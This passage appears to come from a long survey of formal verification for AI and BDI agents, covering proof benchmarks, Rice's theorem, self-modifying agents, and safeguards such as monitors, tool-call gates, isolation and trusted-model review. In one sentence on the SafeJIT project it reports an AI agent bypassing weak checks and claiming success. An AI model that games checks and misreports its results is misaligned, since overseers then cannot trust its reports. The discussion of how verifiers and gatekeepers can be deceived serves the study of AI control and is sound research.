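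These projects show what is possible with expert guidance, but benchmarks measure more directly how often an AI system succeeds by itself. DafnyBench contains 782 programs in which the system has to supply missing annotations such as loop invariants. The five invariants of the waste-store agent are annotations of this kind. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such annotations as a barrier for most developers because they require knowledge of formal logic. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the benchmark's first published result was 68%, with Claude 3 Opus. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 725 of the 782, or 92.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

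Proofs about whole system designs are harder. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or refute statements about real specifications in TLA+, the language used for the protocols in *TraceFix*. The table shows results for two settings of GPT-6.1 Sol, with up to three attempts per problem. The number solved and the cost of each are calculated from the published totals.

| Effort setting | Solved | Success rate | Average proof | Total cost | Cost per problem solved |
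|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 35.7% | 353 lines | $97.75 | About $4 |
| Maximum | 31 | 44.3% | 504 lines | $328.86 | About $11 |

Success also depends on the choice of tool. On a large benchmark in which AI systems write verified code from a specification, 2025 models together solved 82.2% of the problems in Dafny but only 26.8% in Lean, a proof assistant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes the gap to the solvers behind Dafny, which find many proof steps automatically. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that organising the AI agents better cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest competing method, on problems that both solved.

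None of these projects or benchmarks involves a BDI agent program. To use the same approach for Gwendolen, someone would first have to define its reasoning cycle in a proof assistant, as Jensen did for part of GOAL, and also define the percepts that can arrive between steps. AJPF avoids this work because it runs the interpreter itself. The xv6 result suggests that concurrency and proof length need not be obstacles, but it does not show how hard it would be to write these definitions.

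### The property still has to be right

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models especially well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People therefore don't need to read the proof, but they still need to read the theorem, since the checker cannot verify that it states the property they wanted to prove.

In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and worked closely on the specifications, and their prompts totaled about three times the text of their paper. One of their theorems states that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world`, apart from specified error messages. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, just as a motionless rover could satisfy the waste-store contracts. The researchers ran their system to confirm that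 it does respond, but they have not proved that it always will.

*AxDafny* gives a measurable example of the gap between a proved property and a useful program. The system wrote solutions to programming problems and proved them correct, and the researchers then ran the solutions on the problems' original tests.

| Difficulty | Problems | Proved correct | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
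|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the 127 proved solutions failed by giving a wrong answer, but 89 failed by exceeding time or memory limits, which the specifications did not mention. Part of the slowness may come from the automatic translation into Python that the tests required.

The description of the system's surroundings can also contain hidden errors. In the *SafeJIT* project, the agent that wrote the proofs also modeled the process in which the compiler runs, and faults in that model hid two bugs. Asking a different AI agent to attack the result was effective and took few resources. Philipp found some defects only through tests or human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, the AI agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

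AI systems can also write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates them for existing programs, taking an average of 28 minutes and $0.62 per program. For comparison, the paper cites a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying a parser for security certificates. But a specification inferred from a program can repeat the program's mistakes. Given the rover's published plans, such a tool might infer that the agent should record waypoint 4 as inspected when the rover reaches the entrance. A proof that the agent does so would be valid even though the specification is wrong.

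## Does verifiability limit what an agent can do?

The BDI programs of known size that researchers have verified with AJPF have at most a few dozen plans. Better tools may raise that number, but one argument implies that they can only postpone the problem:

1. To verify an agent, a checker must cover every state the agent can reach.
2. A more capable agent can reach more states.
3. A checker can cover only a limited number of states.
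4. Therefore, nobody can verify an agent beyond a certain level of capability.

### Covering states without visiting them

The argument that a checker can cover only so many states, while verification must cover them all, relies on two different meanings of "cover". A checker can visit only so many states, but verification does not require it to visit them all. The proof for a rover with *n* waypoints, for example, holds for every *n* and does not involve visiting any states. Verification does require a result that applies to every state, but a single result can apply to any number of states.

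Abstraction and composition also weaken the argument. One belief can stand for a range of sensor readings, and checking two components separately avoids exploring their combined states.

These methods have drawbacks, such as false alarms and the need to find invariants. A defender of the argument could therefore stop relying on the number of states and claim instead that proofs get harder as agents become more capable, until nobody can find one. That version does not imply a fixed limit. It concerns the effort needed to produce a proof, which AI has recently reduced greatly by writing proofs.

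### Capability and the number of states

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, offer a precise way to ask whether a program restricts it. They start from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the other agents do. They then add a version of each statement in which an agent may act only on its own plans, goals and beliefs. In simplified notation:

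```
<<Ag>> <> win                   // Ag has some way to make sure it wins
<<Ag>>[plans, goals] <> win     // Ag can do so by following its own plans
```

If the upper statement is true and the lower one false, the task is possible but the program cannot guarantee it. In their example, two players compete for a piece of gold in a row of three locations, A, B and C. The gold is at C, the agent starts at the depot at B, and its opponent starts at A. The agent can win by moving right, picking up the gold, moving back and dropping it. Without a plan for picking up gold, the agent can no longer be sure of winning, and the opponent may win instead.

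An agent that does a task well often avoids most of the possible states. The winning run passes through only five states, while a player that moved at random could reach many more and would usually do worse. The inspection rover reaches far fewer states on its fixed route than it would if it chose its own, but it would inspect the same waypoints either way.

An agent that can respond to more kinds of event, however, needs more percepts and usually has to remember more. The satellite's state space, for example, grew enormously once its thrusters could fail. So it is plausible that capable agents have more states when they handle a wide variety of situations, but this is not a general rule.

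### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different argument for an inherent limit comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains the reason with a gatekeeper who has to decide whether programs may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a safe. Someone submits this program:

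```
simulate machine M on input w     // harmless in itself
open the safe                     // happens only if M halts
```

The program is safe if and only if M never halts on *w*. A gatekeeper who could judge every program correctly could therefore tell whether any machine halts on any input, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Another version of the program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To certify that program, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

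Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. A checker could in principle examine them all, but this helps very little in practice because one megabyte allows more than 2^8,000,000 states. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is right about every program with *m* bits of memory needs roughly *m* bits too. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that verifying the checker would then take a bigger computer, and so on without end.

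However, the theorem applies to a procedure that must handle every program. It does not prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, such as the rover's loop over *n* waypoints, and a designer can choose a program with a proof in mind. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems this way, starting with components that provably have the required property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built like this, and all of them have the property.

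One example is the property of always finishing. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so a network with any finite number of layers always finishes. A loop can remove this guarantee, because a language model that runs until it produces an end marker might never produce one. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds a second loop. A counter that stops each loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

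### Losing a program without losing a task

A designer who accepts only certified programs has to give up some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows this by constructing one. Suppose a set of rules certifies only safe programs, and a program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens a vault, which is unsafe, if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would open the vault, and the rules would have certified an unsafe program. They therefore never certify it, so it never opens the vault and is safe. Such a program can be short. For four certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the omitted program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier.

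This program only runs a search that finds nothing, so excluding it doesn't reduce what an agent can do. The effect of certification on capability depends on whether it excludes whole tasks or only some of the programs that could perform them.

Requiring proof that an agent obeys a prohibition need not exclude any task. If the agent must never open a safe, for example, any program can run inside an interpreter that blocks attempts to open it. A short proof about the interpreter shows that the combination never opens the safe, whatever the program inside does, so nobody needs to check the program itself. If the program would never have tried to open the safe, the interpreter blocks nothing, and the combination does exactly what the program would do alone, only more slowly.

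Melo and colleagues describe a similar filter for neural networks. A "judge function" checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with an acceptable one. This requires every input to have an acceptable output, which is not always the case. For example, a rover can stay still if every movement is rejected, but an aircraft would keep flying towards any obstacle ahead.

A promise to finish is different, because certification then does exclude some tasks. Suppose that a set of rules certifies only programs that take a number and always return one. A machine can list these programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, by searching through all possible certificates. Now define a new task:

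```
f(n) = p_n(n) + 1     // run the nth certified program on n and add 1
```

A program can compute *f* and always finish, because every certified program finishes. But *f* differs from p₁ at 1, from p₂ at 2, and from every other certified program on at least one input, so only an uncertified program can compute it.

This limit is inherent but unlikely to matter in practice. Nobody needs *f*, and an agent in the physical world usually has to act before some deadline. With a deadline of *T* steps, a checker can decide everything by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better than this on every program. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines also limit what an agent can do, because an agent that must stop early cannot complete long tasks.

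### Beliefs and stacks that grow forever

AJPF's method assumes that a run passes through finitely many different states. A BDI program can break this assumption in a few lines. Consider this plan for a rover that visits numbered waypoints, written schematically:

```
+!tour(N) :                           // trigger: a goal to tour from N onwards
  { B waypoint(N) }                   // guard: waypoint N exists
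  <- visit(N), +!tour(N+1), report(N);   // body: visit, continue, then report
```

The plan adopts a new goal before it finishes, so `report(N)` stays in the intention until the rest of the tour is over. With twelve waypoints, at most twelve `report` steps are pending. If new waypoints keep appearing, the stack grows forever and no state recurs. The inspection rover avoids this because its plan adopts the next goal as its last step, which leaves nothing pending. The agent's set of beliefs can also grow forever, for example if it keeps a numbered record of every move.

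AJPF can still find a violation in such a program if the search follows a run where one occurs early enough. But if the property holds, the search may never end. No checker could handle all such programs, because a program with two counters that can grow without limit can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies.

Verification can still be possible when an agent has infinitely many states. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) studies systems described by logical facts that actions change. If the number of facts that hold at any one time stays below some limit, a procedure can check a broad class of temporal properties, even if the facts refer to infinitely many different objects. A rover that kept only its latest move number would meet this condition, because it would hold only a few beliefs at a time even though the numbers never repeated. For agent programs, the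 limit has to apply to everything in the state, including unfinished intentions, so the plan for the endless tour would still fail the condition.

Probabilities also make agent programs harder to verify. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) concerns agents that hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and update them from unreliable sensors. For these programs, no general procedure can check properties that use "until" without a time limit. Adding a time limit removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that a general procedure exists, because the description of the starting situation may fit infinitely many models.

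### A small agent that calls a powerful planner

Suppose a verified agent has ten plans, one of which asks an external planner what to do. The planner could be a large neural network that nobody can verify. The satellite already works roughly like this, since a separate numerical component, built with the engineering software MATLAB, calculates its routes. Dennis and colleagues state what they assume about that component in a formula, here slightly simplified:

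```
[] ( A(ag1, query(get_close_to(middle))) -> <> B(ag1, have_plan(middle)) )
```

It means that whenever the agent asks for a route to the middle position, it eventually believes it has one. AJPF did not run the route planner during the check. If engineers replaced the planner with a far better one that used the same messages, the satellite could fly manoeuvres that were impossible before, and the check would have no extra states.

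A planner would let the agent do more, but the guarantee would still cover only when the agent asks for a route and what it does with the answer, not whether the route is good. The planner could return a route that passes through another satellite, and the agent would follow it without violating any of the verified properties. In the extreme case, AJPF could very quickly verify an agent whose single plan is to carry out whatever the planner suggests, but the result would be almost useless.

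A designer can strengthen the guarantee by having the agent check each suggestion. The agent might execute a route only if a small, separately verified component confirms that it keeps a minimum distance from every known object. AJPF could then show that the agent executes only routes it believes have passed. The check can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to measure a route's distance from a list of objects in one pass, without searching for a short and economical route. The planner's inner workings then don't matter for that requirement. The check doesn't help with requirements that nobody can express as a check, and the satellite stays where it is if the planner keeps proposing routes that fail.

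This case contradicts the conclusion that nobody can verify an agent beyond a certain level of capability, provided that "agent" means the part that makes the final choice. If it means the whole system, most of the system remains unverified.

### An agent that changes its own plans

A proof about a program may no longer hold once the program changes. Suppose the inspection rover learns that it often has to come back to finish interrupted readings, and adds this plan at the top of its list:

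```
+danger_red :            // trigger: a red radiation warning
  { B going(L) }         // guard: the rover is on its way somewhere
  <- inspect;            // body: take a reading here first
```

The interpreter chooses the first applicable plan by default, so a red warning during a drive would now trigger a reading instead of the return to the entrance, and the property that AJPF had verified for red warnings would be false. If the same plan were at the bottom of the list, the property would still hold, because the interpreter would reach that plan only when the original one did not apply, for instance when the rover was already returning to the entrance.

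*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* proposes a design for adaptive Gwendolen agents, using a Mars rover as an example. The agent keeps a model of its actions, including each action's preconditions and expected effects. While an action runs, the agent compares its actual effects with the expected ones. A failed action may be retried, but one that fails repeatedly is removed from the model. A planner then looks for existing actions that could replace it, such as a different route to the same waypoint. If there are none, a learning component learns a new description of what the action now does. The planner patches the affected plans, and AJPF verifies the result before the rover uses it.

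This 2020 position paper presents a design but no implementation, and it leaves open when the agent can skip the new check. The way AJPF handles the environment suggests a partial answer. In the satellite study, an action could succeed or fail at any time, so learning that it fails more often would not affect any result that did not assume success. A changed plan body may need the new check, because it gives the agent new behaviour. Slicing could help by showing whether the change can affect anything the property refers to.

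Time is a practical constraint because an aircraft cannot wait an hour for AJPF to finish, as a rover on Mars usually can. The position paper advises against having drones learn from failure and describes a controlled stop as safer.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether its next change will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, and are therefore no longer general, can have a lasting safety certificate.

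That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. An agent could wait to install a new plan until a checker has proved that the modified program still has the required property. If the property holds at the start, it then holds after every change. The agent may have to reject some good plans because it cannot find proofs for them, but it can keep learning. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply if the system permits only suitable kinds of change, but says that this restriction means losing some capacity for self-improvement.

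The paper also argues that a second AI system could not supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor. This argument applies to a supervisor that must judge an arbitrary system unaided, but not to one that requires the system to supply a proof, because a small program can check a proof that it could never have found. Another theorem shows that a system can always deceive a verifier that observes its behaviour on finitely many inputs. This limit does not apply to a verifier that reads the program's text, as Dafny's does.

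### Generating plans from a model of the world

A tool can derive plans from a goal instead of checking them after an agent has written them. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents one such tool, ATLantis. The user describes the environment and states the goal as an ATL formula. The model checker MCMAS looks for a strategy that achieves the goal, and ATLantis turns that strategy into a plan for the BDI language AgentSpeak.

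The test case is a game on a grid of four rows and three columns, in which two agents have to reach a treasure and mine it together. Neither is sure where it or its partner starts. ATLantis generated 11,025 plans for one of the agents in just under five minutes, one for each combination of rows and columns that the agent might consider possible for itself and its partner. Four rows have 15 non-empty subsets and three columns have 7, so two agents give 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 combinations. On a grid of ten rows and ten columns, the same method would need about a trillion plans.

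These plans do not guarantee that the agent will succeed, because if it cannot tell two positions apart, the tool can accept a move that suits only one of them. In the published run, one agent tried to move off the edge of the grid and lost a turn. The agents still head for the treasure eventually because they replan after every observation. The method also requires a correct model of an environment without chance events, and Léveillé has not yet tested it on anything larger than this game.

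### Program size in working systems

A program can have thousands of plans and very little capability, as the treasure game shows. The satellite's program has only 21 plans, but it can control a complicated machine because other components do the calculations. But when a symbolic program has to supply all the expertise itself, wide capability does seem to require a large program.

One example is TacAir-Soar, which flies simulated military aircraft. It runs on Soar, an architecture that chooses actions by matching rules against the current situation, much as a BDI interpreter does with plans. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998) reports that it could fly most of the United States military's fixed-wing missions. In a 1997 exercise it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring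 Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports that its knowledge covers more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep. Each subtask needs at least one way of carrying it out, so although subtasks are not the same as plans, the program is probably at least ten times the size of the verified BDI programs.

TacAir-Soar also performed well. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes a week of training in 1998 in which it flew more than 200 sorties alongside human pilots in simulators. For the first two days it shot down more aircraft than the trainees did. This was partly unwelcome, because its aircraft were too busy fighting to carry out their own missions. The trainees had caught up by the third day.

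The developers validated its behaviour by linking the rules to the documents and interviews they were based on, letting people inspect its decisions as it ran, and asking experts to judge the results. These methods can show that the rules are sensible, but unlike model checking, they do not cover every possible run.

BDI systems were in trials by the same period. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. To make such systems practical, they gave up some of the expressive power of their theory of beliefs and intentions.

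The limits of these programs come from their reliance on logical rules written in advance, not from verification. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) gives two reasons why architectures such as Soar became less popular: they work only in domains that people can describe with logical statements, and they need many rules written in advance. Both problems exist whether or not anyone tries to verify the program. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) uses Soar for an air-mobility project partly because Soar's rules are in first-order logic, which makes them easier to verify.

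### Verifying agents based on language models

A language model has no list of plans for a checker to read. Researchers disagree about whether to replace such models with something verifiable or keep them and verify the rules around them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. The aim is an AI system that provably meets its specification, or does so with a known probability. One approach is to extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as verified code. According to the document, this reduces capability because a system may not be able to write down everything it can do, just as a physicist could program a rocket's steering but not the process by which they recognise their own mother. Other approaches are to build systems from verified components, starting with the hardware, and to develop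 verifiable models of how an AI system affects the world.

*The Singapore Consensus* describes such world models as still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn them. The agent would build a simplified symbolic model of its surroundings as it gained experience, measure how far that model deviates from what it observes, and reason formally about the model. This would address a weakness of the satellite study, where people chose the simplifications. But the agent would measure the error in situations it has already met, and the error may be larger in new ones.

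*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that a system designed for proof could escape Rice's theorem, but predicts that the first general AI will not be such a system. It estimates from attendance at AI conferences that only about 9% of researchers work explicitly on safety, and infers a chance of about 91% that the first general AI will be an arbitrary program with no safety built in. This inference is weak because the share of attendees who work on safety is not the probability that the first general AI will have safety built in, and a few well-funded teams could decide the outcome. The paper's more persuasive point is that developers build whatever works best, which so far has not been the kind of system that is easiest to verify. But this is a prediction about developers' priorities, and it does not show that verifiability limits what an agent can do.

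Others leave the model as it is and check its actions against formal rules. *VeriSafe Agent* (2025) uses logic to check the actions of an AI agent that operates a mobile phone. Pérez-Acle cites related work on gates that approve or block each of an agent's tool calls. Such a gate can enforce a prohibition if the record so far is enough to determine whether the next call would break it. The agent can be any size, as with the satellite's planner.

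Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita both list what existing safeguards give up in return for their guarantees. The table combines their lists.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier for extensions to an operating system | Admits only programs it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Proof-carrying code | Each program must come with a proof | Safe programs whose proof is missing or too long |
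| Computation budget | Stops every program after a set amount of work | Long computations |
| Run-time monitor | Blocks forbidden actions as they occur | Advance knowledge of whether the program will be blocked |
| Limited planning horizon | The agent looks only a set number of steps ahead | Long-term strategy |
| Isolation | The agent has no access to networks or machinery | Most direct effects on the world |
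| Review by a trusted AI model | One model checks code written by another | Certainty, since the evidence is only empirical |

Testing can't replace verification if the agent might be working against the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle also tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them. Each program obtained its gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then did the opposite. Seven gatekeepers misjudged these programs every time, and only the one that ran every program for the full time allowed judged them correctly.

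### Tasks without a complete specification

A proof needs a formally stated property, and for open-ended tasks nobody can write down everything that matters. A person who asks an AI agent to arrange a good holiday could not define "good" in logic. Melo and colleagues regard this as the main practical difficulty with their filter because, although the filter is simple to build once a judge function exists, nobody knows how to define one that captures human values.

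One reply is that safety does not require a complete specification. Rules such as "never spend more than £1,000" and "ask before paying" are easy to state, and they apply to any holiday. They leave the quality of the holiday to the language model, just as the satellite's program leaves the route to its planner. An agent could still obey both rules and book the wrong week, because the proof covers only the mistakes that someone foresaw and prohibited.

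Whether a rule can be verified also depends on its wording. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring something the agent visibly does, such as calling an audit function before it acts, because a finite record can show that the agent complied but can't show that a program will never do something. By this standard, "obtain approval before the first payment" is a better rule than "never make an unwanted payment".

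Many important rules depend on words that are hard to define. The rule "Do not send confidential information to strangers" requires something to decide what is confidential, probably another language model. The satellite's abstraction engine does a similar job when it turns a pressure reading into a belief. A proof can show that the agent never sends a stranger anything labelled confidential, but the accuracy of the labels has to be tested. A pressure threshold is far easier to test than a judgement about confidentiality.

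Duties to act are harder still. Pérez-Acle uses the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A gate can block an injury it recognises in advance, but it cannot make an agent notice that someone needs help or work out how to help them.
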